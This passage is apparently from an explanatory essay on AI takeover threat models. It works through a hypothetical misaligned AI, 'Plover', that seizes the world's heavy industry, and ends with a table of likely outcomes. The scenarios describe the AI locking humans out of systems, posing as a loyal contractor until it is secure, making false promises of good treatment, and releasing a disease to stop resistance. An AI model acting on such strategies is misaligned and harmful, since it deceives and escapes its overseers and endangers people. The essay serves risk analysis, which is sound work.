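Belief in survival could also weaken resistance. People who expect to die if an AI wins will take great risks to stop it, while people who expect a comfortable life may surrender early. If they are right, surrendering might save many lives. But an AI planning a takeover would want people to expect good treatment whether or not it intended to provide it, so its promises would be poor evidence. People would need evidence about its goals that it couldn't control.

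### From a story's assumptions to its ending

How a takeover story ends depends mostly on four assumptions about the AI: how strong it is, whether it has rivals, whether it cares about people at all, and how patient it is. Changing only one of them can give the same plot a very different ending.

Suppose a mining company trains an AI called Plover to run its excavators, refineries and power stations. The training goes wrong, and Plover's goal becomes building as many telescopes as possible. Governments hire it to rebuild their ports and power grids until it runs most of the world's heavy industry, and one night it locks everyone else out of the systems it runs.

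In one version, Plover is far stronger than humanity, has no rival, is patient, and would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. It can win without killing many people because nobody can resist. Its growing industry would soon make Earth too hot to live on, so it pauses for a month to build shelters. The delay means it loses access to about one 60-billionth of the reachable galaxies, much less than it was willing to give up. People survive but remain disempowered, in shelters or, if Plover waits a little longer, on an intact Earth.

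If Plover is indifferent instead, the takeover goes the same way, but Plover never pauses. If its energy use doubles every year, its heat warms the planet by several degrees within about ten years. Everyone dies in the years after that, although Plover never attacks anyone. A slower Plover would only reach the same point later.

A Plover that cares slightly about people could also kill them because it is impatient. If it discounts the future by 1 percent a year, it loses more than 800,000 times as much from a month's delay as it would give up for people. So it keeps building and saves only those it can shelter without slowing down. It would accept the delay only if it were willing to give up about a thousandth of everything for people.

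Next, suppose that Plover is patient again but has a rival of about equal strength, an AI that controls the world's shipping. Neither can stop to build shelters without risking defeat, and each seizes farmland and power stations to keep the other from taking them. Billions of people die unless the AIs can agree to share the burden and check that neither is cheating. If they do, the story could end as it did when Plover had no rival.

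Finally, suppose Plover has no rival but is only slightly stronger than humanity. Governments can still bomb its factories, so it releases a disease to stop them, and most people die before it is secure. Its slight concern for people makes much difference only then, when it feeds and shelters the survivors. More people might have lived if Plover could have kept acting as a loyal contractor until nobody could threaten it.

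The table sets out these versions and two more, one in which an impatient AI cares a lot about people and one in which no AI is strong enough to seize power. How well the survivors live depends mostly on what the AI wants for them.

| Strength | Rivals | Concern for people | Patience | Likely ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far stronger than humanity | None | Slight | Patient | Permanent disempowerment with few deaths |
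| Far stronger than humanity | None | None | Either | Extinction |
| Far stronger than humanity | None | Slight | Impatient | Extinction, or a small group of survivors |
| Far stronger than humanity | None | Strong, about a thousandth of its resources or more | Mildly impatient | Permanent disempowerment with few deaths |
| Far stronger than humanity | An equal AI | Slight | Patient | Billions of deaths, unless the AIs reach an agreement |
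| Slightly stronger than humanity | None | Slight | Patient | Billions of deaths, then disempowerment for the survivors |
| Too weak to seize power | Many AIs | None | Patient | Comfortable disempowerment, while laws protect people's property |
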